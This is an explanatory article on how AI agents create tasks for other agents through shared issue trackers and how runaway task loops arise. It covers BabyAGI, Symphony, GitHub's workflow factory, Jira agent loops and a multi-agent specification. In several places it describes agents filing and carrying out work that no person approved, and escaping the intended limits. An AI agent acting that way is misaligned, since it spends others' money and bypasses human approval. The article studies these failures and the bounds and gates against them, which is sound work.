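# Recursive task creation among AI agents and the loops it can cause

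## What does it mean for AI agents to create work for other agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools over many steps. Some tools search the web, edit files or run code. Others let the agent add a task to a software team's list. If a second agent takes its work from the same list, the first agent's output becomes the second agent's input. In recursive task creation, agents create tasks that other agents carry out, and those tasks may lead to further tasks.

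Having agents create tasks for other agents is usually a sensible way to get a large job done. But the agents can keep opening and closing tasks that no person asked for after the useful work is done, while somebody pays for every call to the model.

### A bug report and what follows from it

Suppose a customer of an online shop cannot redeem a coupon because she typed a space after the code. An employee reports the bug in the shop's issue tracker, a shared list of tasks (called issues or tickets), each with a status and an assignee. GitHub Issues, Jira and Linear are well-known examples. The new ticket is a trigger, an event that starts an automated run. A dispatcher, which may be a plain program or an agent, assigns the ticket to a coding agent. The coding agent makes the checkout page ignore stray spaces and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code base that goes to a reviewer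 before anyone merges it.

The reviewer in this shop is another agent. It finds that the change works, but it files a new ticket because the gift-card field on the same page has the same flaw. The original fix passes through the pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release software after a change, and customers can type spaces again. Meanwhile, the gift-card ticket is also a trigger, so the dispatcher assigns it to a coding agent. The result goes back to the reviewing agent, which may find something else.

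Nothing has gone wrong so far. The gift-card ticket is probably worth having, and a careful human reviewer might well have filed it. But no person decided that the shop should spend money on it. The shop could add an approval gate, where work waits until a person allows it to continue, or a bound, which is a limit on count, depth, time or money that software enforces outside the model's judgement. Without either, the sequence ends only if the reviewing agent eventually has nothing to add.

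### Repetition, helpers and shared queues

Writing about agents uses the word "loop" for several situations, and the shop's is only one of them.

An agent can get stuck in a loop on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly call the same tool with the same arguments, or that alternate between two states. The remedies it lists are fairly simple because everything happens inside one run. A program can cap the run at, say, 50 steps. It can also reduce each action to a short fingerprint (a hash) and report a loop if the same fingerprint recurs within a chosen number of steps. The program can then break the loop.

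An agent may also start helper agents within a single run and give each of them part of the job. The main agent in Auto-GPT, an open-source system from 2023, could create other agents and halt any of them, according to *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023), a paper that proposes a general framework for multi-agent systems. The paper warns that agents could multiply until they exhaust the computing resources, and suggests a module that tracks consumption and stops the creation of new agents near a threshold. This is a harder problem than a repeated tool call, but the parent agent is an obvious place to put the control because it started the helpers and can stop them. The work also normally ends with the run.

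The shop's agents, by contrast, leave tasks in a shared queue that persists after each run ends. The reviewing agent may finish well within its 50 steps, report success and shut down, but its ticket remains in the queue, and the agent that picks it up gets a new allowance of 50 steps. Limiting the length of each run therefore doesn't limit the number of runs. Comparing fingerprints would not help much either, since the two agents keep separate histories and a ticket about gift cards does not look like a ticket about coupons. To see that the two tickets are related, an engineer needs their lineage, which is the record of the task, agent and trigger each one came from, back to the first request. Because tasks persist between runs, recursive task creation is a separate problem rather than a variant of the stuck agent.

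A task loop is recursive task creation that continues without useful progress and without an effective stopping rule. If agents convert ten thousand files to a new format and create a ticket for each, the queue is very long, but they are not in a task loop because the work is progressing. If two agents argue about a variable name until a limit stops them after five tickets, they have wasted some money, but they are not in a task loop either because the stopping rule worked.

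This is close to the definition of an "infinite agentic loop" that Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. They define it as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions, or actions that add to the stored state, with no effective bound on the path. They stress that loops are common in agent programs and often legitimate. The bound has to cover the path that repeats, so a limit somewhere else in the code is not enough. Their definition leaves out usefulness because they look for the failure in source code, which doesn't show whether a run is getting anywhere, and they therefore set purely unproductive behaviour aside.

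Both halves of the question are harder to answer for a shared queue. Hou and colleagues count ticket creation among the side effects that an agent may have. But in the shop, the path from the reviewing agent back to the coding agent runs through the issue tracker and its trigger settings, so an engineer could read all the code of both agents and find no loop in either. Whether the fortieth ticket is still useful is a judgement about the product, and two competent people might disagree about it.

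### Why anyone wants recursion

A large job has to be split into smaller jobs before anyone can do it, and often nobody knows at the outset what the smaller jobs are. *DANA* (2024), a paper on a different agent design, describes how Auto-GPT handled this. The agent wrote a list of tasks for the problem and began to carry them out. Whenever it could not accomplish a task right away, it broke the task into sub-tasks and worked on those. According to the paper, developers used Auto-GPT quite successfully for open-ended work such as internet research and business analysis.

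Agents also discover new work while doing their assigned tasks. A coding agent that notices a security hole while fixing a coupon field should report it, and the natural place is an issue tracker. If the shop banned its agents from creating tickets, it would lose useful reports like this one along with the pointless ones.

Splitting a job, however, has a natural end that adding to it lacks. If every sub-task is smaller than the task it came from, the agents must eventually reach pieces they can do in one go. A follow-up task need not be smaller than its parent. The gift-card ticket is about as large as the coupon ticket, and a later one could easily be larger. Even splitting is safe only as long as the pieces shrink, and a language model may restate a difficult task in new words and call the result a sub-task. This may partly explain Auto-GPT's mixed record. *DANA* reports that it often got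 stuck in loops, which confined it to jobs slightly too tedious for people but not too complex. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* attributes the looping to the way the program chained its "thoughts" together, which was also what let it take on complex tasks, and finds the problem worst when the task is complex or ambiguous.

### How a queue fails

Task loops take three basic forms, and the coupon bug can illustrate all of them.

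In a cycle, the work returns to the same task. Suppose some of the shop's older coupon codes contain spaces, and the fix removes those spaces as well as the stray ones. A testing agent finds that the old codes no longer work and files a ticket to restore the spaces. A coding agent restores them. The original complaint is now valid again, and an agent that monitors failed checkouts files it. Each ticket is correct when it is filed. The queue stays short, and the sign of trouble is that the same request keeps coming back, possibly in different words.

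In branching, one task creates several others. If the reviewing agent attaches three new tickets to every fix, the first bug leads to three tickets, then nine, then 27, and all of them can be different. The mean offspring, the average number of new tasks that one task creates, determines whether the queue dies out or grows. Branching uses the most resources of the three forms and is probably the easiest to notice, because the number of open tickets climbs.

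The remaining form is a series of new but pointless tasks that never converges. The reviewing agent asks for a clearer function name, then a comment explaining the function, then a test of the example in the comment, then a tidier layout for the test file. No ticket repeats an earlier one and only one is open at a time, so a check for duplicates finds nothing and the queue length looks normal. Someone has to judge whether the tickets are worth doing. Real queues can mix the forms, for instance when one branch of a growing tree of tasks becomes a cycle.

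### BabyAGI, a task list that wrote itself

BabyAGI is an early and much-copied program of this kind. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, published it in the spring of 2023. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traced it to a fashion for using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder". Nakajima wondered whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, could run the whole company, and later concluded that the program worked better as an agent for carrying out tasks.

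BabyAGI gives the language model three jobs in rotation, which *Multi-Agent Collaboration* treats as three separate agents. The execution agent takes the first task off the list and writes a result. The task creation agent receives that result, along with the overall objective and the open tasks, and writes new tasks. The prioritisation agent then orders the list, and the next round begins. A Korean blogger, hskimim (2023), in *[오픈 소스 공부] babyagi 에 대해 알아보자*, traced the opening rounds for the objective "Solve world hunger". The first task was to develop a task list, and the second was to identify the regions and populations that hunger affects most. It is hard to imagine a result that would lead a model to treat this objective as complete.

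At first this was fairly harmless. Nakajima's original version did not act on its own answers, Kahn reported, though other developers soon built versions that did. In the basic setup, the task list also existed only in the memory of one running program, so anyone could stop the work by switching the program off. But the code that hskimim reproduced in May 2023 already included a cooperative mode, in which several copies of BabyAGI could work from one shared list.

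Whether the program ever stopped by itself depended on small details of wording. In the May 2023 code, the task creation prompt asked for a numbered list of new tasks and forbade any other output, so the model had no way to answer that nothing remained to do. hskimim expected new tasks to become fewer over time, because the prompt ruled out overlap with open ones, but thought this would take many rounds and that users should choose a suitable number of repetitions. *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, a Chinese-language walkthrough, reproduces a later version that lets the model answer, "There are no tasks to add at this time." That version prints "Done." and quits once the list is empty.

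The task list is still unlikely to become empty. Each round removes one task, so the list gets shorter only when the model adds none, and the prioritisation prompt includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks". The creation prompt rules out overlap only with incomplete tasks. It lists no completed tasks except the most recent, so nothing in it prevents the model from creating the same task again a few rounds later. The short script therefore allows cycles, branching and an endless series of new tasks.

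Some other versions of BabyAGI had even looser stopping rules. In the Python version from LangChain, an open-source library for linking calls to language models, the loop stops only when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. By default there is no maximum, so the loop continues even when the task list is empty. The code also turns every non-blank line of the model's reply into a task, so a reply that no further work is necessary would be added to the list. The JavaScript version stops when the list is empty or it reaches the maximum, according to its documentation, LangChain's *BabyAGI*.

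Of these exits, only the maximum is a deterministic bound, because the others depend on the model's output. Hou and colleagues make the same point about a program that kept calling a model for as long as the model asked for web searches. People around BabyAGI immediately saw the practical risks. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk of such programs was accidental large bills from OpenAI. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, a description of the system that Nakajima had GPT-4 write from the program's code, lists the risk of overload if the program generates tasks faster than it completes them.

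Nakajima later changed the design in a follow-up program, BabyCatAGI. According to a summary by E2B, its task creation agent runs once, at the start, and the execution agent then works through the list. Because nothing adds to the list afterward, the program finishes as long as each task does. However, it loses the ability to add tasks based on what it learns while doing others, which was the point of BabyAGI.

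## How do agents create tasks in today's issue trackers?

BabyAGI kept its task list in the memory of one script. Software companies have since connected agents to the issue trackers their engineers already use, so an agent's ticket can now appear in the same list as everyone else's. OpenAI, GitHub and Atlassian, which makes Jira, have each described their version in enough detail to follow a task from creation to finished change.

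### Symphony, an agent for every open ticket

*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) traces OpenAI's Symphony system to a team that had decided to have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write all of its code. Each engineer opened a few Codex sessions, assigned tasks and checked the results. Most people could manage three to five sessions before they began to forget which one was doing what. The agents were fast, and the engineers' attention had become the bottleneck. The team therefore stopped supervising sessions and let the agents take their work from Linear, its issue tracker.

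Symphony uses the Linear board as a state machine, so a ticket's status determines what may happen to it next. A typical ticket moves from "Todo" to "In Progress", then to a review status, then to "Merging" and "Done". Symphony only reads the board and starts agents, and the agents change the statuses, write the comments and attach the pull requests.

According to the specification that Kotliarskyi and colleagues published with their post, Symphony reads the board every 30 seconds by default. A ticket qualifies for an agent if its status is on a list of active statuses, no agent already has it, and fewer than ten agents are running. A ticket in "Todo" also has to wait until every ticket that blocks it is finished. Symphony takes qualifying tickets in order of priority, oldest first when priorities are equal. It gives each ticket its own folder and starts a Codex session there, with the ticket's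 text in the prompt.

Symphony rechecks the ticket's status after each turn, which is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent. If the ticket is still active, the agent gets another turn, up to a default maximum of 20 per session. This doesn't cap the total number of turns on a ticket, because Symphony checks again about a second after the session closes and can open a new one if the ticket is still active.

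Symphony handles crashes and stalls similarly. If an agent shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony stops it and schedules a retry. The wait before a retry starts at ten seconds and doubles with every failure until it reaches five minutes. Teams can change the maximum wait, but the specification has no setting to limit the number of attempts, so a ticket can keep getting new sessions until a person or an agent changes its status. This persistence is most of the appeal, since engineers no longer have to check each window for stalled sessions and nudge them. But a ticket that no agent can finish will keep using model calls until somebody notices.

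### How Symphony's agents add to the board

Agents create some of the new tickets by splitting a large job. An engineer files one ticket for an agent to study the code base and write a plan, for instance for an infrastructure migration. After the engineers approve the plan, the agent turns it into a tree of tickets and records which ones depend on which. In one case the team marked an upgrade of React, a library for user interfaces, as blocked by a move to Vite, a build tool, and the agents didn't start the upgrade until the move was complete.

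Agents file other tickets on their own initiative, like the gift-card ticket in the coupon example. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that this happens regularly at a large company. While writing or reviewing code, agents there often notice possible improvements outside their current task, such as fixing a performance problem or adopting a better architecture. They file these as new issues, which engineers can evaluate and schedule later. Agents also pick up many of these follow-up tasks.

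The main safeguard here is the engineer who schedules the follow-up, but the specification lets each team decide whether an engineer does this. Symphony's record of a ticket includes its title, description, priority, status, labels and blockers. It has no field for the ticket's author or the ticket it grew out of, so the dispatcher cannot distinguish an agent's ticket from an engineer's. If an agent files a ticket as "Todo" and nothing blocks it, Symphony will start another agent on it as soon as a slot is free.

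A team can write a stricter rule into its workflow file, which holds the settings and the instructions that every agent receives. Under the file in *opensymphony 1.3.3*, an independent implementation of the design, agents must put follow-up tickets in "Backlog", link them to the current ticket, and leave them alone until a person moves them to "Todo". This gives the team an approval gate and some lineage. Software enforces part of the gate, because the dispatcher ignores "Backlog", which is not on the list of active statuses. But the agents have write access to Linear, so keeping a new ticket out of "Todo" depends on the model following its instructions.

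On some teams at OpenAI, the number of merged pull requests rose by 500% in the first three weeks. This figure is hard to interpret because it covers only some teams over a short period, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues give neither the absolute numbers nor a comparison with teams that worked in the old way. They also argue in the same post that pull requests are only a means to an end. The rise is good evidence that far more changes were merged, but much weaker evidence of how much the product improved.

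Several of the reported benefits come without numbers. A product manager or designer can file a feature request and get back a package for review, including a video of the feature at work. Engineers can also file speculative tickets and discard the results they don't like. Kotliarskyi and colleagues put the cost of a failed exploration at close to zero, apparently meaning that it takes little human attention, since the model still has to run. However, engineers lost the ability to correct an agent halfway through, and some results missed the mark completely. The team still handles ambiguous problems in interactive sessions.

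OpenAI does not intend to maintain Symphony as a product, but its design has spread. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* mentions a version for GitHub Issues and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Atlassian's *Jira WORKFLOW.md Generation Prompt* (2026) has an agent set up Symphony for a Jira project. The agent must first get a person to approve which statuses count as active. The proposed setup checks Jira every five seconds once it is running. Its instructions discourage the working agents from asking a human to do routine steps.

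### From discussion to pull request at GitHub

The best public figures on such chains come from the Peli's Agent Factory experiment. A team from GitHub Next, Microsoft Research and elsewhere built more than 100 agent workflows and ran them mostly in the repository that holds the software for writing such workflows. In GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory*, the team acknowledges that it took the idea to an extreme and that most repositories won't need dozens of workflows. It also jokes that no one can read all the outputs except another workflow, which is a fair description of how the factory operates.

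Many of the workflows post reports in GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to the repository, and never change the code themselves. *Meet the Workflows*, Peli de Halleux's 19-part tour of the factory, describes one called Terminal Stylist, which reviews how the project's command-line messages look and suggests improvements. It posts in the forum because style is often a matter of taste, which is easier to settle in a discussion. Another workflow then turns the suggestions into issues, a dispatcher assigns the issues to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, and Copilot opens the pull requests.

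Two workflows create most of the tasks derived from text. Plan Command runs when a developer types "/plan" in a comment on an issue, and it breaks the issue into smaller ones that agents can handle. The last part of GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* credits it with 761 proposed pull requests, of which the project merged 514 (67%). No other workflow in the factory has a higher volume. Discussion Task Miner continuously scans the forum for tasks that might otherwise get lost. Its issues led to 105 pull requests, of which the project merged 60 (57%). In one chain that GitHub verified, discussion 13934 led to issue 14084, which led to pull request 14129.

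De Halleux's account of Go Module Usage Expert, a workflow that reviews the outside libraries the project depends on, shows the difference between the two. The workflow found an update to a library called actionlint and posted a review. De Halleux asked the planning agent to look for tasks in the review. The agent created a parent issue with five sub-tasks, and further workflow runs solved them. Agents wrote the review and did the work, but a person decided to act on the review.

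Discussion Task Miner removes that decision. It reads the forum, much of which is written by agents, so an agent's report can become an agent's task without anyone asking for it. Terminal Stylist's 31 reports became 25 issues through Discussion Task Miner and Plan Command. De Halleux gives similar counts for three other workflows: Documentation Noob Tester, which reads the documentation as a newcomer would and reports confusing steps; Typist, which looks for places where the code could specify its data types more precisely; and Repository Quality Improver, which examines the project from a different angle each day.

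| Workflow | Discussions | Issues | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation Noob Tester | 62 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Typist | 57 | 22 | 25 | 19 |
| Repository Quality Improver | 59 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Terminal Stylist | 31 | 25 | 20 | 16 |

(The 20 pull requests for Terminal Stylist follow from its 16 merged ones and the merge rate of 80% that de Halleux reports.)

In all four cases there are fewer issues than discussions, ranging from about one issue for every three discussions for Documentation Noob Tester to four for every five for Terminal Stylist. This is mildly reassuring, because it means the factory does not turn everything an agent reports into a task. But these ratios cover only the step from report to issue, so they are not the mean offspring of a task. To know whether the chain sustains itself, we would also need to know how often a merged change leads to a new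 report. Terminal Stylist and Repository Quality Improver also report daily, regardless of what happened to their earlier reports, so new material keeps arriving.

Only nine of the 21 pull requests that began with Documentation Noob Tester were merged. De Halleux attributes this to the workflow's exploratory nature, since some of its ideas were too ambitious to carry out immediately. That may well be right, and the rejections also suggest that the review process was working. Still, agents wrote 12 pull requests that the project had not merged when de Halleux counted, and each used computing time and probably some reviewer time.

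The merge figures for different workflows should not be added together, because the same pull request apparently counts for more than one workflow. GitHub credits Discussion Task Miner with pull requests from issues it created, and de Halleux credits Terminal Stylist with pull requests from issues that Discussion Task Miner or Plan Command created.

The dispatcher, Issue Monster, assigns issues to Copilot one at a time and opens no pull requests itself. According to GitHub, assigning them one at a time prevents the chaos of several agents working on the same code in parallel. It also limits how quickly the factory can spend money on issues assigned this way, but not the total. If other workflows file issues faster than Copilot can close them, the queue gets longer.

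Issue Arborist, a housekeeping workflow, groups related issues under parent issues. By the time GitHub described it, it had created 18 parent issues and posted 77 reports in the forum where Discussion Task Miner looks for tasks. GitHub restricts which events can start a workflow and how much a single run can create, and people took part at several points in the chains that the team describes, so the factory is not a runaway system. But the team deliberately built a path from one agent's writing to another agent's assignment because it was useful.

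### Jira and the search for unassigned work

Atlassian's Jira has a new Coding Agent, as well as automation rules that assign work to agents as a project progresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian evolves Jira into an orchestration hub for developers and AI agents* (July 2026).

An automation rule has a trigger, optional conditions and a series of actions. The trigger can be a new ticket, a new label, a change of status or a time of day. Atlassian's *Connect any coding agent to your system of record* describes rules whose actions can also start three outside agents, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude. In one of Atlassian's examples, a monitoring system raises an alert, a bug ticket appears in Jira, and a rule starts an agent. The agent gathers operating data and the company's instructions, looks for the cause, drafts a pull request and attaches a summary to the ticket. In another example,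 a rule goes through all open security tickets every morning. The agent opens pull requests for the simple ones and flags the complex ones for a person.

Jira records every such start in its audit trail, which should help explain later why an agent ran. The conditions can also keep agents away from tickets that are not ready for them. However, some of the events that start agents can come from agents themselves. Atlassian suggests having an agent add the label "Needs Refinement" to a ticket that lacks information, and a new label can trigger an agent. Whether one agent sets off another therefore depends on the team's rules, and a large company may have hundreds of them, written by different people.

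Atlassian has also announced "agent loops", which it says continuously scan the backlog for well-defined, unclaimed tickets, without needing a particular event for each one. The loops pass these tickets to Jira Coding Agent, which writes and tests a change, and then open a pull request. A separate agent checks every pull request against the company's coding standards before a person looks at it and decides whether to merge it. Atlassian uses "loop" to mean a process that is always on, which is not necessarily a task loop.

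Most software teams have a long backlog of tickets that somebody once thought were a good idea, and an unassigned ticket does almost no harm while it sits there. Once a program is looking for unassigned tickets, an agent may start work on any of them. The workflow file in *opensymphony 1.3.3* treats the backlog as a safe place for agents' suggestions because nothing happens there. If a team let its agents file follow-ups in a Jira backlog and then switched on agent loops for the same backlog, no person would need to approve anything before the pull request. Requiring tickets to be well defined would probably not help much, since a language model can easily write a ticket with a clear title, a description and acceptance criteria.

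There is little evidence yet on how agent loops perform. ITPro's *Atlassian introduces 'always-on' capabilities for agentic development workflows* reported that they were in private early access. The figures in Atlassian's announcements concern other things. Atlassian credits its automation engine with saving teams such as those at the carmaker Rivian more than 750 hours per developer every year, over a third of a normal working year, but that figure describes the engine before outside agents were added. It also reports that teams whose AI tools made the most use of Atlassian's data about their company shipped roughly 64% more per developer, but those teams may well be better organised in other respects.

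### Agents on both sides of a pull request

The companies' own accounts help explain how these systems work, but they cover only a handful of places. The best broader count available is of code reviews. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), a paper for the software engineering conference ESEM, searched a dataset of public GitHub events from January 2024 to April 15, 2026 for pull requests that AI agents had both written and reviewed.

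Many agents work through their user's account, so it is hard to tell whether an agent wrote a pull request. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb accepted two kinds of evidence. One was a text signature that the product leaves, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a link to a Codex task. The other was an account the vendor controls, such as the bot account of the review tool CodeRabbit. For some products, they accepted only the text signature. They did not accept the name of a branch (a working copy of the code) as sufficient evidence, since any user can start a branch name with "codex/". They set aside 1.7 million of about 4.6 million candidate pull requests, nearly all of which had only a branch name as evidence.

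Of the remaining 2,830,284 pull requests by identified agents, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed the pull request in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. A few thousand pull requests had both kinds of review. Copilot reviewed its own pull requests in 166,442 cases, about two thirds of all those with an AI review, so the overall figure depends heavily on one product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that a review by the same product may be part of its built-in workflow. When the products differed, the most common combination was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer.

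AI review of agent-written pull requests grew very fast during 2025. In the first quarter, they found 40 pull requests reviewed by the same product that wrote them and 57 reviewed by a different one. By the third quarter, there were 57,080 and 25,492. Much of this growth must reflect the arrival of new products, as many autonomous coding agents first appeared in early 2025, and the small starting total of 97 makes the growth rate look large. The third-quarter total of more than 80,000, in public repositories alone, is more informative than the growth rate.

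The absolute numbers are lower bounds, because they exclude agents that leave no signature. The 8.8% could be too high or too low, because the pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't attribute may have had fewer AI reviews or more. They had no data on human reviewers, so a person may have read many of these changes.

AI reviews tend to arrive quickly, so an agent will often have responded before a person has opened the page. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its first AI review was 1.2 minutes when different products wrote and reviewed it, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both. The gap probably has more to do with which reviewers were involved than with favouritism. Google's Gemini Code Assist took a median of half a minute, while Copilot, which did most of the same-product reviewing, took almost 18 minutes. The same-product figure is also based on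 only about a third of the pairs, because the rest lacked usable timestamps.

A loop requires a review comment to lead to another change or ticket, which then leads to another review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb call these pull requests "closed-loop", but they mean only that AI both wrote and reviewed them, and they did not count the rounds of review and revision that followed. Often there may have been nothing to revise, as Codex reviews averaged fewer than one comment per pull request.

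Some teams require their coding agents to respond to every actionable review comment. The workflow file in *opensymphony 1.3.3* requires the agent to treat each such comment as blocking, whether it comes from a person or a bot, and either change the code or reply with a justified objection. After pushing a change to an existing pull request, the agent adds a label that requests a new AI review, and it repeats this process until no comments are outstanding. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, and the exchange ends when the reviewer has no more comments or the coding agent declines to make the requested changes. How soon that happens depends partly on what reviewers comment on. CodeRabbit labelled about 29% of its comments on Codex's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring and 21% as nitpicks, so roughly half asked for improvements to code that it had not flagged as faulty.

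## How does a queue begin to create its own work?

A queue begins to create its own work when finishing one task leaves behind something that an agent treats as a new request. That can be a ticket, but a label or a changed file may be enough.

The coupon shop shows most of these routes separately. CleverThis' *CleverAgents Autonomous Development Agent System Specification* describes, in unusual detail, a real design that combines them. One agent launches 18 supervisors, which run indefinitely and mostly dispatch short-lived workers. With the default settings, 38 agent sessions run at once. The supervisors coordinate only through issues, pull requests, comments and labels on Forgejo, a self-hosted counterpart to GitHub. This lets the replacement for a crashed agent pick up the work from Forgejo, but it also means that almost anything an agent writes there can start another agent.

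The specification sets out what the agents must do but does not record what they did. The CleverAgents sequences below therefore show where a loop could form in this design, but they are not evidence that one has formed.

### A label or comment starts the next agent

Suppose the shop has a triage agent that checks tickets and a writing agent that improves them.

1. An employee files a vague ticket, which starts the triage agent.
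2. The triage agent adds the label "Needs detail".
3. The label starts the writing agent, which expands the description and removes the label.
4. The edit starts the triage agent again. The longer description raises a new question, so the agent puts the label back.

This is a cycle because the work keeps returning to the same ticket. It continues only while each agent's output matches the next agent's trigger and the triage agent keeps finding something missing. If agents' edits didn't trigger the triage agent, the sequence would end at step 3.

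The corresponding path in CleverAgents is longer and passes through the code itself.

1. An agent merges a change into the main branch, the version of the code that all other work builds on.
2. Architecture Guard, an agent that looks for inconsistencies and poor structure, notices that the branch has changed. It scans the code and files a refactoring ticket for each problem.
3. Project Owner, an agent that triages new tickets every five minutes, approves some of them.
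4. A worker carries out one of the tickets, a reviewing agent approves the result, and the sequence returns to step 1.

No person has to approve any of these steps. CleverThis has the Guard skip its scan if the main branch is unchanged, which saves money on a dormant project, but the agents' own merges also count as changes. The loop continues as long as the scan after each merge finds something that Project Owner approves. It produces a series of new tickets, which branches if one scan finds several problems.

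A good refactoring may leave the Guard with less to report, but some of the Guard's criteria can conflict. It reports functions longer than 50 lines and blocks of code that are more than 70% similar. A worker that splits a long function into two similar ones could resolve one finding and cause another.

An obvious precaution is to have agents ignore posts from the system's own account. CleverThis (2026) included this in its April instructions for Human Liaison, an agent that checks every two minutes for comments, reviews and tickets from people. The later specification gives the reviewing agents a second account, because Forgejo does not let authors approve their own pull requests. If the liaison still checked only for the first account, it would mistake the reviewing agents for people. Under the April instructions, it files an issue when a reviewer asks for a small, clear change, so the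 same request would reach the worker on the pull request and also enter the queue as a new ticket. The specification requires agents to sign everything they post, so a filter that checked for the signature would avoid this mistake.

### Each fix gives the reviewer something new to object to

A review can keep a pull request open without ever repeating itself. In CleverAgents, the sequence could run as follows.

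1. A worker opens a pull request.
2. A reviewing agent with instructions to concentrate on error handling requests a change.
3. The worker pushes a fix, which makes the pull request eligible for another review.
4. The next reviewing agent concentrates on performance and requests a different change, so the worker returns to step 3.

CleverThis rotates the reviews through ten areas of focus, with a custom mix every third cycle to encourage chance discoveries. This probably catches more faults than ten identical reviews would. However, better error handling won't satisfy a reviewer focused on performance, so new requests keep coming and never converge, or they form a cycle if one reviewer asks the worker to combine two functions and the next asks it to separate them. A single approval ends the exchange, even if earlier reviewers requested changes, so it continues only if every reviewer finds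 something serious enough to withhold approval.

The design limits such exchanges in several ways, but each limit covers only part of the process. A worker stays with a pull request for at most ten review rounds. But a supervisor must then assign a worker to every open pull request from the system's main account unless the pull request is waiting for a person, so another worker could begin another ten rounds. Workers also ask for human help when the same error keeps returning, but in this sequence every objection is new. System Watchdog, an agent that audits the others, counts attempted fixes in the comments and asks for a person after three failures. This may stop the exchange, depending on whether the watchdog counts a fix as a failure when it satisfied one reviewer but not the next.

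The exchange can also spread beyond the pull request. Workers may file separate tickets for problems outside their task, as the reviewing agent in the shop did with the gift-card field. Each ticket leads to its own pull request and reviews, which adds branching.

*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about what happens as reviews accumulate. It analysed 7,416 comments that 29 reviewer bots left on 4,532 pull requests by coding agents. Merged pull requests with more bot comments tended to have taken longer to merge (a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match). On pull requests with more bot comments, the comments also tended to be less relevant to the code on average (a correlation of −0.20). GPT-5.1 rated the relevance, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human raters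 on a sample of 200 comments.

We would expect this if reviewers ran out of important objections and moved on to minor ones. But both correlations are weak, and a difficult change would probably attract more comments and take longer anyway. Fatima and colleagues describe the volume of comments as the primary driver of longer resolution times, which correlations cannot establish. Over half of the comments did not fit their categories for how a reviewer expresses a point, and were largely status notices and other automated output. The study did not trace which comments led to new commits and further reviews, so its data cannot show how often a loop formed. With an average of only 1.6 bot comments per pull request, most exchanges must have been short.

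### A failed task comes back

Two specialist agents can pass a ticket back and forth even if each follows its rules correctly. *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical customer who was charged for support she never received and wants her access restored. Her request could move through an issue tracker like this:

1. The support agent reads that there is a problem with a charge and reassigns the ticket to billing.
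2. The billing agent reads that the customer has lost access and reassigns the ticket to support.
3. The change of assignee starts the support agent, which applies the same rule as before.

This is a pure cycle. It happens only when a request spans two specialities and neither agent handles the part it understands or checks where the ticket has already been. In the blog's example, the agents pass the request back and forth 40 times before a limit on turns or tokens stops them. The number is illustrative, but the logic is sound. Better specialists would not necessarily help, because each agent is already right that part of the request belongs to the other. Splitting the ticket into a refund request and an access request would solve the problem.

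A failed task can also return without a second specialist. The CleverAgents specification allows this sequence.

1. A worker claims a ticket with a comment, and the ticket's status changes to "In Progress".
2. The worker fails and posts another comment to release its claim.
3. The ticket stays "In Progress", because the permitted status changes do not include a step back to "Verified", the status of approved tickets that nobody has started.
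4. The supervisor prefers unfinished tickets to comparable new ones, so it soon gives the ticket to another worker.

Prioritizing unfinished work is reasonable because a half-built feature is of little use. It also means that a ticket no agent can complete keeps returning near the front of the queue. The cycle continues if each new worker treats a permanent cause of failure, such as a missing permission or a contradictory requirement, as temporary.

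Attempts become more expensive within a run. CleverThis has workers try a sub-task twice with the cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and then move through two stronger models to Claude Opus 4.6. The schedule lets attempts with Opus continue "forever". The specification separately tells the supervisor or watchdog to request human help after at least three failed fixes at the highest level. An agent that followed only the schedule would never stop, so stopping it depends on that request working.

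### A monitor reports what the repairs cause

The cycle over spaces in the shop's old coupon codes was a simple example of this mechanism. CleverAgents has a more complex one. Every five minutes, System Watchdog checks whether any tests are failing on the main branch, because a failure there blocks all further merges. For each failing test, it files an urgent ticket to skip the test and a second ticket to fix the underlying problem. Suppose a test of the checkout page fails only now and then.

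1. The test fails on the main branch, and the watchdog files both tickets.
2. A worker handles the urgent ticket first and skips the test, which unblocks the other agents.
3. An agent that looks for gaps in the tests finds that nothing covers this part of the checkout, and files a ticket.
4. A worker writes a similar test. It happens to pass in the pipeline, so an agent merges it.
5. The new test fails on the main branch a few hours later, and the sequence returns to step 1.

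Each round of this cycle also leaves a repair ticket behind. The cycle continues as long as the fixes remove the symptom but not its cause. It ends if a worker properly completes the second ticket from step 1. A reviewing agent could also end it at step 4, because CleverThis has reviewers check for 16 patterns that make tests unreliable. But urgent tickets take priority over everything else in the system, so the agents could keep restoring service and never reach the repair tickets.

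The same mechanism produces branching when one repair breaks several things. A change that breaks five tests leads to ten tickets. Requiring all tests to pass before a merge makes this less likely, but it helps little with tests that fail at random.

A monitor can add to the problem it measures. The watchdog ends the sessions of supervisors that are late with their status reports, investigates the cause and files a diagnostic ticket. If the supervisors are late because the tracker is overloaded, the restarts and extra tickets add to the load. How easily this could happen depends on the threshold for lateness. In one passage a supervisor counts as late when it is 20% overdue, and in another only when its last report is twice as old as expected.

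### An agent hands on the whole task

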